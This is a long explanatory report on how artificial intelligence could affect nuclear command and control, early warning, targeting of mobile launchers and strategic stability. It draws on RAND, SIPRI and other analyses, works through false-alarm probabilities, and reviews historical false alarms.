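# How AI could affect nuclear command, early warning and targeting, and why adversary perceptions matter

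## Nuclear command, secure retaliation and strategic stability

Nuclear-armed states are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to the systems they use to watch for attack, search for each other's weapons and inform their leaders in a crisis. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) argued that the effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe AI can do as on what it can actually do. For example, an enemy that believed AI software could find its missile launchers could take dangerous steps even if the software rarely found one.

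Geist and Lohn wrote for RAND, a US research organisation, after three workshops in 2017 where nuclear-security specialists and AI researchers considered the world of 2040. The claim therefore rests on expert judgement and strategic reasoning, not measurement. The participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could badly damage the nuclear balance, but they disagreed about how. Testing the claim requires evidence of what the machines can do and of what rival governments have thought they can do.

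### From sensor to launch crew

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, links, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it has about 250 components on the ground, in the air and in space.

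Early warning starts with satellites that detect the infrared glow of a missile launch. Ground radars then track the missiles in flight. A warning and assessment system combines these reports to assess whether an attack is under way. It uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, because a fault or freak reflection that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor is unlikely to cause one in the other at the same time. The US military calls this "dual phenomenology".

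Military leaders and the president receive the assessment and confer. In the United States, the president alone can order a launch. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that three men in Russia are believed to hold the briefcases that can authorise nuclear use, and that the defence minister or the chief of the general staff must cosign an order from President Putin. China publishes much less. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites an outside assessment that orders would most likely go directly from the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, to the launch units, bypassing the regional commands that would run a conventional war.

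An order then has to reach the forces, possibly after an attack has begun. For this, the United States keeps hardened communications satellites, an airborne command post in case those on the ground are destroyed, and aircraft that relay orders to submarines. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, recalled serving on one of the crews that receive such orders. During a midnight shift in a bunker under Montana in the Cold War, the Pentagon sent him and his crewmate an emergency message to ready dozens of Minuteman missiles.

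*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan 2025) lists five functions of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from US doctrine: managing the forces, planning for their use, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces to carry them out. The first three go on every day. In some crises leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate, but in others the whole process would have to be completed in minutes.

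Every part of the nuclear command chain has to meet two conflicting demands. The weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise. An article in War on the Rocks describes this as the "always/never" dilemma, a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver. Requiring a second signature or an extra code makes unauthorised use harder, but it also adds a step that can fail when the order is real. Shortcuts make a real order easier to carry out but increase the risk of unauthorised use. Giles David Arceneaux of the University of Colorado argues that states endanger stability when they give lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis.

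A false warning can start a nuclear war even when both demands are met. The president, believing that missiles are on the way, gives a lawful order to launch, and the crews carry it out perfectly, although no one has attacked. The quality of the information entering the chain of command therefore matters as much as the locks on the weapons.

### How states keep the ability to retaliate

A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. The threat to it comes from counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, describe a secure second strike as a priority for all nine nuclear-armed states and perhaps the most important driver of their modernisation programmes.

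States protect their weapons by hardening them, moving them, hiding them or getting them off the ground in time. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The split of Russia's intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) between silos and mobile launchers comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

| Type of force | United States | Russia | China | Main protection |
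|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 400 | 126 | about 343, many perhaps empty | Hardened structure, or launch before impact |
| Mobile ICBM launchers | 0 | 198 | about 132 | Movement |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 | Concealment at sea |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 | Dispersal, or take-off on warning |

Missile silos are heavily reinforced, but their locations are known. They protected missiles well when attacking missiles were inaccurate, but accuracy has improved so much that Geist and Lohn consider silo-based ICBMs to have long been vulnerable. Missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads increase that vulnerability, since a single missile can threaten up to ten silos. Leaders who fear such an attack come under pressure to launch first or launch quickly.

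Firing fast means launching missiles after an attack is detected but before the incoming warheads land, which is called launch under attack. Many writers use "launch on warning" for much the same thing. In a 2019 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, the retired US admiral James Winnefeld explains that the United States built this ability so that it could respond before an attack destroyed most of its forces, their command system and the president. He considers four cases, in which the attack is real or not and the president launches or does not. Two are avoidable disasters: holding back through doubt when the attack is real, and launching missiles that nobody can recall when it is not. Winnefeld would add the option of a delayed response, while Blair wanted to remove launch on warning from the president's choices.

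A mobile launcher, a large vehicle that carries a missile by road or rail, avoids this bind because it does not depend on speed to survive. An attacker must either know where it is when the attacking weapon arrives or bombard the whole area where it might be. Submarines are even harder to find, but they are also harder to reach with orders. Bombers are vulnerable on the runway, but they can take off on warning and, unlike missiles, turn back if the alarm proves false.

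Russia and China both depend heavily on mobile launchers. About three-fifths of Russia's ICBMs are mobile, and they account for roughly half the warheads that its ICBM force can carry. Counting launchers is misleading for China because its silos are new and may not all be loaded. The Pentagon has said only that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields, so China may have roughly as many mobile ICBMs as loaded silo-based ones. About 288 of China's 620 warheads are assigned to land-based mobile launchers, including those for the shorter-range DF-26, according to Kristensen and Korda's estimates.

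The two governments' reasons are partly the same, since both face an adversary with accurate missiles and have a great deal of territory in which to move vehicles. According to Geist and Lohn, Moscow thought at the start of this century that it could secure its deterrent by relying on mobile ICBMs and scrapping its big Soviet-era silo-based missiles. Russian leaders have also long held that US missile defences could one day threaten their ability to retaliate. On that view, a handful of surviving missiles is not enough, because the defences might stop them all.

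China's reason has more to do with the size of its arsenal. Its stockpile is about a sixth the size of the American one, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that nearly all its warheads are stored separately from their launchers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes China's strategy as "assured retaliation", meaning that China would survive a first strike and then retaliate. This strategy doesn't require China to launch within minutes, but enough of its force must survive the first strike to respond.

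Both countries have hedged this bet with silo-based missiles. Russia is bringing in a new heavy one, the Sarmat, years behind schedule. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that China's silo building leaves its forces more open to a disarming strike in the near term than their numbers suggest. Silos make more sense if China means to launch from them on warning of an attack, and the Pentagon believes that China is building the satellites and radars to do so. China reaffirmed in November 2025 that it would never use nuclear weapons first.

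The United States has no mobile ICBMs and keeps more than half of its deployed strategic warheads on submarines. A breakthrough in spotting mobile missile launchers would therefore hurt Russia and China far more than the United States, no matter which country achieved it.

### Three kinds of stability

Strategic stability exists when no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first, escalate in a crisis or race to build arms. Geist and Lohn divide it into three parts that cover different spans of time.

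- **First-strike stability** exists when no state can attack another out of the blue without serious fear of a devastating reply.
- **Crisis stability** exists when a confrontation already under way is unlikely to escalate to nuclear use, whether by choice or by accident.
- **Arms-race stability** exists when neither side has a military advantage that it could exploit, so that neither expects to gain much by building more.

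Measures that improve one kind of stability often don't improve the others. Suppose a state sets its missiles to fire, with no further order, as soon as sensors register a nuclear explosion on its soil. This improves first-strike stability, because a surprise attacker could not expect to escape retaliation. But suppose a nuclear weapon then goes off by accident at one of the state's bases during a tense standoff, after both sides have moved forces to show resolve. The missiles would launch even if leaders on both sides wanted to stop there.

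Launch under attack involves a milder version of the same tradeoff. It discourages a deliberate first strike by making retaliation more certain, but it leaves less time to find out that a warning was false. More reliable early warning would ease this tradeoff, and Geist and Lohn count it among the ways AI could make nuclear war less likely. Using the same technology to find launchers would increase the risk.

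### Rules, classifiers and language models

Computers have helped to run nuclear forces since the 1960s, mostly by following rules that engineers wrote. A rule-based warning program might raise an alert if a heat source exceeds a set brightness for a set number of seconds and moves along a path that fits a ballistic missile. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile warning still relies on rule-based software, and that human operators validate what it detects. They add that planners have preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and open to checking. When a rule-based program raises a false alarm, an engineer can find the rule responsible and change it.

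Machine learning replaces the written rule with one that a computer derives from examples. A simple case is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. To build one that finds missile launchers in satellite photographs, engineers collect thousands of images and label each "launcher" or "no launcher". They feed these to a model, a large formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The model computes a score for each image, say between 0 and 1. A training procedure compares the score with the label, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the errors stop falling. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose formulas consist of many layers of simple calculations. Training networks with many layers is called deep learning.

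The finished classifier gives a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a detection. Lowering the threshold catches more launchers but also flags more lorries, and raising it has the opposite effect. No threshold removes both errors unless the scores separate launchers from lorries perfectly, which they rarely do on real images.

Unlike a trained classifier, a rule-based system follows rules that a person can read. Mishra and Reiner instead set rule-based systems apart as deterministic, meaning that the same input always yields the same output, but a trained classifier with fixed parameters can be just as repeatable. The classifier's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers, none of which means much alone, and engineers learn how it performs chiefly by testing it. Good results on test images are evidence about how it will perform on similar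 images, but much weaker evidence about how it will perform on a launcher under a new kind of camouflage.

For some nuclear tasks, there are almost no real examples on which to train AI. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and there has never been a nuclear exchange, so there is no real training data for one, as Geist and Lohn note. Simulations and wargames can fill part of the gap, but they reflect their designers' assumptions. Geist and Lohn also point out that the same lack of experience limits human advisers.

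A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It produces whole passages by repeating that prediction, and developers train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Unlike a classifier for launchers, which can only return scores for launchers, a language model can summarise an intelligence report, translate an intercepted message or propose a response to a blockade. It writes about a situation unlike anything in its training text as fluently as about a familiar one. This fluency makes it useful to a busy staff but does not indicate whether its answers are right.

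A decision support system is defined by its job rather than its technique. It is any software that gathers, ranks or interprets information, or suggests options, for a human who decides. It may contain written rules, classifiers, a language model or all three, and it can affect a launch decision without being connected to a launcher. For example, a classifier might flag vehicles leaving a Chinese missile base, and a language model might include that flag in a summary of the day's intelligence. An adviser who then reads that Chinese missile forces are dispersing would not see the classifier's score or the threshold that triggered the flag. Shanahan warns that much of the AI that shapes a nuclear decision may sit in ordinary intelligence and conventional military systems outside NC3, and that the people deciding may not know it is there.

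## Where machine learning is used in nuclear forces today

There is plenty of public evidence that machine learning is used around nuclear command and control, but very little that it is used within it. Herbert Lin of Stanford University writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that it is not publicly known how any particular nation uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* called the way each country's military is adopting AI "obviously a well-kept secret".

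The fullest public survey, which Saalman wrote for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in February 2026, covers the United States, China and India. Because governments disclose so little, she also drew on technical journals, news reports and company announcements, and the strength of her entries varies widely. Some describe working software, while others infer that AI could be useful in a particular system. For example, she writes that pattern recognition would help China's DF-26 missile hit moving ships, which is plausible but doesn't show that China has installed it.

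The table sorts the evidence into four grades. "In use" means someone reports working software, and "funded" means a contract or development work exists. "Stated" means officials have announced an intention, and "speculative" means an analyst thinks the use is plausible. Most entries concern organisations that also do non-nuclear work.

| Function | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
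| Missile warning | Speculative | Funded: research on tracking hypersonic weapons | Speculative |
| Intelligence analysis | In use: satellite images and drone video | In use: a commercial imaging satellite | In use: image processing on fighters |
| Planning and advice | Funded: decision support tools | Funded: wargames and language-model trials | Speculative |
| Communications | Funded: network security | Funded: detection of cyber threats | No public evidence |
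| Maintenance and production | In use: bomber inspection and warhead research | Funded: weapons-laboratory research | In use: missile production |

### The evidence by function

An error could do the most harm in missile warning, where evidence of machine learning is also thinnest. American missile warning still relies on rule-based software. Saalman names several US command systems into which the Air Force might integrate AI, including a very-low-frequency radio receiver and the president's conferencing links, but these are only candidates. In China, the Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI that predicts the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which is harder to project than a ballistic missile's because they manoeuvre on the way to their targets. A state-owned Chinese missile maker began work in 2015 on deep learning that recognises targets from the combined data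 of several radars. Both are research efforts, and neither shows that the software has reached an operational warning centre. India's public discussion of AI in missile defence consists of a few academic papers.

The use of AI is much further along in intelligence analysis. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that the US military already used AI to process satellite images and drone video. They presumed that such software would also support the intelligence behind decisions about nuclear use. Chinese military units and space institutes ordered image-analysis and data-fusion systems for satellites in 2020. In 2022, China equipped its commercial Jilin-1 satellite with AI that reportedly identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. Precision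 is the share of the software's identifications that are correct, so it doesn't measure how many objects the software missed. According to Saalman, India's nuclear-capable Rafale fighters carry a French image processor that works up to 100 times faster than earlier models, though she doesn't connect it to a nuclear mission.

The clearest American evidence on planning and advice comes from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in an October 2024 speech published by STRATCOM that it was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex situations in which time is short. Chinese military researchers have connected an experimental military AI system to two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human enemies. A Chinese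 supplier has built an AI wargaming simulator called AlphaWar. The Chinese military also uses the DeepSeek language model, reportedly for non-combat support. None of this shows that a language model is advising on a nuclear strike.

The evidence on communications is mostly about protecting networks. In the United States, work is under way to use AI in NC3 cybersecurity, which is the closest thing to a confirmed use inside the nuclear command system. A Chinese military contract from 2020 paid for an AI platform to detect cyber threats, with no stated nuclear role. Saalman also lists a B-52 bomber communications unit as an AI application. The unit combines a 5G network, cloud computing and a satellite link, and is hardened against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. It could carry data for AI programs, but nothing in that description requires machine learning.

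The most concrete examples are in maintenance and production. Drones collect data about the surface of B-52s so that crews can maintain the aircraft more efficiently and safely. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, uses AI in modelling and simulation. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that up to 15,000 scientists at the US national laboratories would use its models, partly for work on nuclear weapons security. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's warheads, has published research that uses deep learning to simulate the debris from very fast collisions. In India, the director of a defence laboratory said in February 2025 that the laboratory was using AI to streamline production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi.

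There is little record of AI in the long-range missiles themselves. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI on the American Trident II submarine missile. She notes that the American silo-based Minuteman III has sophisticated navigation but does not learn or adapt as an AI system would. China's submarine-launched missiles don't feature in Chinese discussions of AI either.

### Modernising the American command system

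Machine learning needs digital data and networks that can carry them, and much of American NC3 was built without either. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes many components that use analogue technology, which the Pentagon is only now converting to digital. The conversion should make the system faster and help its parts work together, but it also creates openings for cyberattack that the old equipment did not have.

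STRATCOM described its part of this work in 2024 as a move to modern computing infrastructure, including protection against electromagnetic pulses and secure cloud computing for its most important applications. The costs are hard to isolate because the Congressional Budget Office's 2025 estimate of $946 billion over ten years, cited by the Congressional Research Service, covers all American nuclear forces, including new missiles, submarines and bombers.

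Nobody is fully in charge of the conversion. The commander of STRATCOM formally leads the NC3 enterprise, but Hays argues that too many responsibilities remain divided among other organisations. The work must also fit with Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a wider Pentagon effort to connect the sensors and forces of all the military services.

Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He said that it needed data scientists, and he spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". His reference to a gap is decent evidence that adoption was at an early stage, at least in the parts of the architecture he could discuss publicly.

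Admiral Richard Correll has since succeeded Cotton and inherited a roadmap for NC3 technology. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) heard at his nomination hearing that the next commander would need to carry it forward. At STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium in the summer of 2026, he called the wider nuclear modernisation a "once-in-every-other-generation" effort. The Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor* reported him as saying that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and also integrating AI and autonomous systems. He listed these separately, so the remark doesn't establish that AI is going into NC3. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reported that, in a 2026 speech in Tampa, he treated AI largely as part of the threat, alongside information warfare and precision weapons.

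### Russia and the other nuclear states

Russia's best-known examples involve automation, which need not mean machine learning. Depp and Scharre (2024) describe Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia was then developing, as autonomous, but engineers can give a vehicle considerable autonomy with written rules. Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack destroyed the leadership, dates from the 1980s. Russian officials said in 2018 that they had "improved" it, which is too vague to show whether it now uses machine learning.

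In its 2022 defence AI strategy, Britain promises human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This wording allows for AI in those systems but doesn't disclose any. France also flies Rafales in its nuclear force, and they may carry the image processor that Saalman reports on India's, but this is speculation. SIPRI's survey did not cover Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. All three disclose so little about their nuclear forces that their silence about AI is hardly evidence that they don't use it.

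### Conventional systems that can see nuclear forces

Depp and Scharre warned in 2024 that automation could creep into nuclear operations if states made no formal agreements. They also pressed the Pentagon to explain what its promise of a human in the loop required, such as whether a person could just hand the president an algorithm's recommendation to attack or must understand the data and form an independent judgement.

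Scharre and Depp returned to the subject in June 2026 in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. Their main addition was that they judged putting AI into nuclear operations to be "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. The department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it used AI for analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran. They also noted modest diplomatic progress, since China had publicly agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

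Conventional military AI can also collect nuclear intelligence, so the low priority of nuclear AI is less reassuring than it sounds. The most prominent example is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to develop software that could pick out objects in drone video. Shanahan led the project when he was an Air Force general. The current system, supplied by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other reports on a shared map. Software marks possible targets, and military staff decide what to do about them.

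Suppose American commanders use a system of this kind to protect aircraft carriers from the DF-26, a road-mobile Chinese missile that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Satellites photograph the missile bases and nearby roads, and a classifier flags the launchers. Each flag may also give the position of a nuclear weapon. An analyst could make that information useful for a nuclear attack just by sending it to a different office, without altering the satellite or retraining the classifier.

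China could not tell the two uses apart by watching the satellites, which would pass overhead in either case. Inspectors could not easily tell them apart either. Lin points out that arms-control monitors could generally see the submarines and silos they were counting, whereas nobody can tell what a computer is doing without viewing the code it is running. A determined government could disguise that code. An American assurance that Maven had only conventional targets would therefore be very hard to verify, even if it were true, and rivals would have to guess.

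Shanahan's warning about AI in ordinary intelligence applies directly to STRATCOM. GovCIO Media reports that STRATCOM relies on data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the whole American military.

AI in conventional forces could also create nuclear danger, depending on what it attacks. Lin imagines a system authorized to make non-nuclear attacks on the satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also supported the enemy's nuclear forces, its leaders could mistake the strike for the start of a much larger attack. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) makes the related argument that autonomous weapons and AI decision support open new paths to nuclear escalation that existing risk-reduction efforts do not adequately address.

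### Weighing each use separately

Lin thinks much of the debate goes wrong by treating AI in nuclear forces as a single proposal. The possible uses range from letting a computer decide to launch, which he regards as absurd and says nobody has seriously proposed, to the auto-complete in the word processors that nuclear staffs almost certainly use to write reports. The uses worth arguing about fall in between. His examples are predicting when parts will fail, planning a cruise missile's route before a conflict, combining sensor data that could signal an air attack, and suggesting courses of action to commanders.

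He considers a use less risky if mistakes would have minor consequences, if industry is pursuing the same application, and if people have time to review the output. He also sees less risk when there are clear criteria for judging the software, a way to isolate it when it fails, and a way to limit the damage.

Software that predicts when a bomber part will fail does well by these standards. Airlines want similar software, mechanics can inspect the part, and staff can later check the predictions against maintenance records. Planning a cruise missile's route is a harder case because staff can check the route at leisure in peacetime but cannot fully test it against an enemy's defences. Software that combined all the early-warning data to decide whether an attack was under way would do badly by almost every standard, since people would have only minutes to review a judgement that could start a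 war.

The risk also depends on the forces that use the software. Lin notes that giving up vulnerable silo-based missiles would reduce the danger from false warnings, whatever software produced them, though he takes no position on whether to do so. He also suggests that AI could strengthen human control over nuclear weapons in some settings.

This way of weighing drawbacks and benefits works best for a government's own equipment, which it can test, isolate or switch off, unlike a rival's AI. Lin listed an adversary's use of AI as a separate subject in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a talk for Pugwash, an international forum of scientists concerned with disarmament. An adversary could use AI to interfere with nuclear command, mislead decision-makers or make the other side's forces easier to destroy.

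Shared intelligence software is hard to classify, even for the government that owns it. A program that flags vehicles in satellite images might easily meet Lin's criteria in peacetime, when analysts have a week to check its results. In a crisis, the same program's output could reach a nuclear commander within minutes, before anyone has time to look at the images.

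## Early warning: what machine learning could add and how it could fail

A ballistic missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States. In that time, American officers have to detect it, check that it is real, work out what it threatens and reach the president, who has to decide what to do. Machine learning could improve several of these steps, but it could also weaken the best protection against a false alarm, which is that different kinds of sensor tend to make different mistakes.

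### From launch to decision

Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculated how much time a US president would have to order a launch before Russian weapons destroyed American missiles in their silos. Their example is an attack from the Russian missile base at Dombarovsky on the American base at Minot, North Dakota. This is the most favourable case for radar confirmation because the route passes almost directly over the American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. The table gives approximate minutes after launch. The radar times and deadlines follow from their other figures by subtraction.

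| Event | Ballistic warhead | Hypersonic glider |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | First few minutes | First few minutes |
| Radar detects the weapon | 8 | 17 |
| Last moment to order a launch | 22 | 19 |
| Weapon arrives | 31 | 28 |
| **Time to decide after radar detection** | **14 minutes** | **2 minutes** |

Satellites can detect a missile during the three to five minutes its motors burn. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe how software automatically generates an alert once the data pass preset thresholds. Senior officials at command centres then check the alert against further sources.

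The warhead comes into the radar's view about eight minutes after launch. According to Fetter and Sankaran, current US doctrine allows the president to launch ICBMs under attack only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. Saltini and colleagues describe a stricter rule, in which even an alert requires detections by two independent systems.

The president must give the order at least nine minutes before the warheads arrive so that all the missiles can leave their silos. That leaves 14 minutes after radar confirmation, and officers need part of that time to confer, reach the president and explain what they know. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) includes an account by Robert Gates, later defence secretary, of a false alarm under President Carter. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, knew that the president would have three to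 seven minutes to order retaliation.

A hypersonic glider rides into space on a ballistic missile, re-enters the atmosphere soon afterwards and glides the rest of the way at a height of 40 to 50 kilometres. It arrives only three minutes sooner than a ballistic warhead, but the radar detects it nine minutes later than it would the warhead because the glider flies lower. Infrared sensors on satellites can follow the glider throughout, because friction with the air heats it. A glider attack would therefore give plenty of warning, but nearly all of it would come from these sensors.

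Fetter and Sankaran suggest that the United States might respond by relaxing the radar requirement and instead requiring one satellite system to detect the launch and another to detect the glider in flight. They doubt that the problem is pressing, since an attacker would need hundreds of intercontinental gliders to threaten all 400 American silos.

Machine learning can do little to change this timetable. A program that assessed an attack instantly would save time on the ground, but the radar would still detect the glider at minute 17 and the deadline would still be minute 19.

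### What machine learning could add

The most modest use is filtering out objects that aren't missiles. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes this project and two related ideas. One is to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches. The other is to check sensor readings for odd patterns that suggest the sensor is broken.

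Tracking is harder, especially for manoeuvring gliders. Missiles can also release decoys, which software must tell apart from warheads. The Pentagon wants more sensors for both tasks. In February 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military, planned to demonstrate cheap sensors in orbit within two years. More sensors would produce more data than analysts could review by hand in a few minutes.

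Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one picture. A faint heat signal and a faint radar track might each be too weak to trigger an alert, but a program that found them in the same place at the right times could reasonably report a missile. It could also dismiss a strong heat signal if a radar that should have detected a missile had found nothing. Agahi reports that the Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

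Finding signs of an attack before launch could gain far more time than any of this, because the missile's flight time would no longer set the limit. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US research effort to train software to search satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or another adversary is preparing to launch. Other US military experiments have looked for earlier and broader signs, such as troops gathering near a border. Such warning might come hours or days ahead but would be much more ambiguous. A country that moves its missiles out of their bases may be preparing to attack, or it may be protecting them from an attack it fears.

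Many specialists think that better warning would make crises safer. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 32 specialists, conducted for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. Improved confidence in warning was among the benefits they mentioned most often. They expected fewer false warnings, less uncertainty and more chances to de-escalate.

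The argument for machine learning is strongest for precautions taken before any launch. Officers who are unsure about an alarm may send bomber crews to their aircraft or put a flying command post in the air, and the other side may detect these moves and respond with its own. When journalists asked the Pentagon after American false alarms in 1980 whether such a chain reaction could happen, an unnamed official could only express the hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Software that exposed a false alarm within seconds could prevent this sequence.

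### What one alarm is worth

How much an officer should trust an alarm depends partly on how likely an attack was beforehand. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a warning system checks for an attack at regular intervals, and the chance of an attack at any check is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 checks when there is no attack.

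Over 10 million checks, there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 1,100 alarms would be real, so one alarm would imply about a 9 per cent chance of attack. The general rule is:

*odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)*

Here the detection rate is 9,900 times the false-alarm rate, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900. But the odds were so low before the alarm that it is still probably false.

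A second sensor with the same error rates, but whose errors were independent of the first's, would confirm about 98 of the 99 attacks. It would repeat only 1 in 10,000 of the first sensor's false alarms, or about 0.1 false alarms over 10 million checks. If both sensors raised an alarm, the chance of an attack would be about 99.9 per cent.

Suppose instead that the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because the same sunlight or software causes errors in both. Both sensors would report 98 real attacks and about 500 false ones, so the chance of attack after two alarms would be only about 16 per cent.

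| Chance of attack before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After two alarms with half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 99% | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 99.9% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | Over 99.99% | 95% |

If each check covered an hour, the middle row would mean roughly an 8 per cent chance of an attack in a given year. That is surely too high for ordinary peacetime, so the top row may be more realistic. The bottom row could describe a severe crisis.

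Suppose a machine-learning filter cut both sensors' false-alarm rates tenfold, to 1 in 100,000. Starting from the middle row, one alarm would imply about a 50 per cent chance of attack instead of 9 per cent. But if both sensors' data passed through the same filter, and the second sensor repeated half of the first one's false alarms as a result, two alarms would imply a chance of only 66 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for the unfiltered, independent sensors.

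The same concern applies to relaxing the radar requirement. Two infrared satellite systems could still provide good confirmation if they rarely made the same mistakes, but we would need evidence of that. It is a safer assumption for an infrared system paired with radar.

The first column, the estimated chance of an attack before any alarm, matters just as much. Officials were sceptical of the November 1979 false alarm from the start. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes this partly to low tension between Washington and Moscow. The National Security Archive describes relations as already worsening, but nobody was expecting an attack that night. The same fault would have been much more convincing in a real crisis. Software that looks for launch preparations could make a false alarm more convincing even in peacetime. If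 it wrongly led officers to put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, a single false alarm would look 91 per cent likely to be real.

### Where false alarms have come from

The historical record is incomplete, particularly on the Soviet side, where almost no documents are available. Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The table draws on Podvig's account and, for the United States, the National Security Archive's. NORAD is the North American Aerospace Defense Command, the joint US-Canadian headquarters for missile warning.

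| Date | Country | What happened | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | United States | A radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon | Sensor data |
| January 1978 | Soviet Union | A commander showing a radar site to a visiting official ran its computer in training mode | Training data in a live system |
| November 1979 | United States | Software simulating a Soviet attack reached NORAD's live displays | Test data in a live system |
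| June 1980 | United States | A failed chip changed the number of missiles in NORAD's messages | Communications computer |
| September 1983 | Soviet Union | Satellite software mishandled a signal in difficult light | Processing of sensor data |
| January 1995 | Russia | A radar detected a Norwegian research rocket | Interpretation of a real rocket |

In 1979 the simulated attack appeared simultaneously on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and ICBMs. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles. The radars had not detected any either. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the satellites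 could detect launches almost anywhere on Earth, while the radars covered missiles from nearby submarines and warheads that had risen above the horizon.

Many accounts blame a technician who loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because test software had moved "inexplicably" into the live display and NORAD could not reproduce the fault. Sources also disagree about the date of the most famous detail, a phone call to Brzezinski. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was told by telephone in the middle of the night that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and learned that it was a false alarm one minute before he meant to call Carter. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980.

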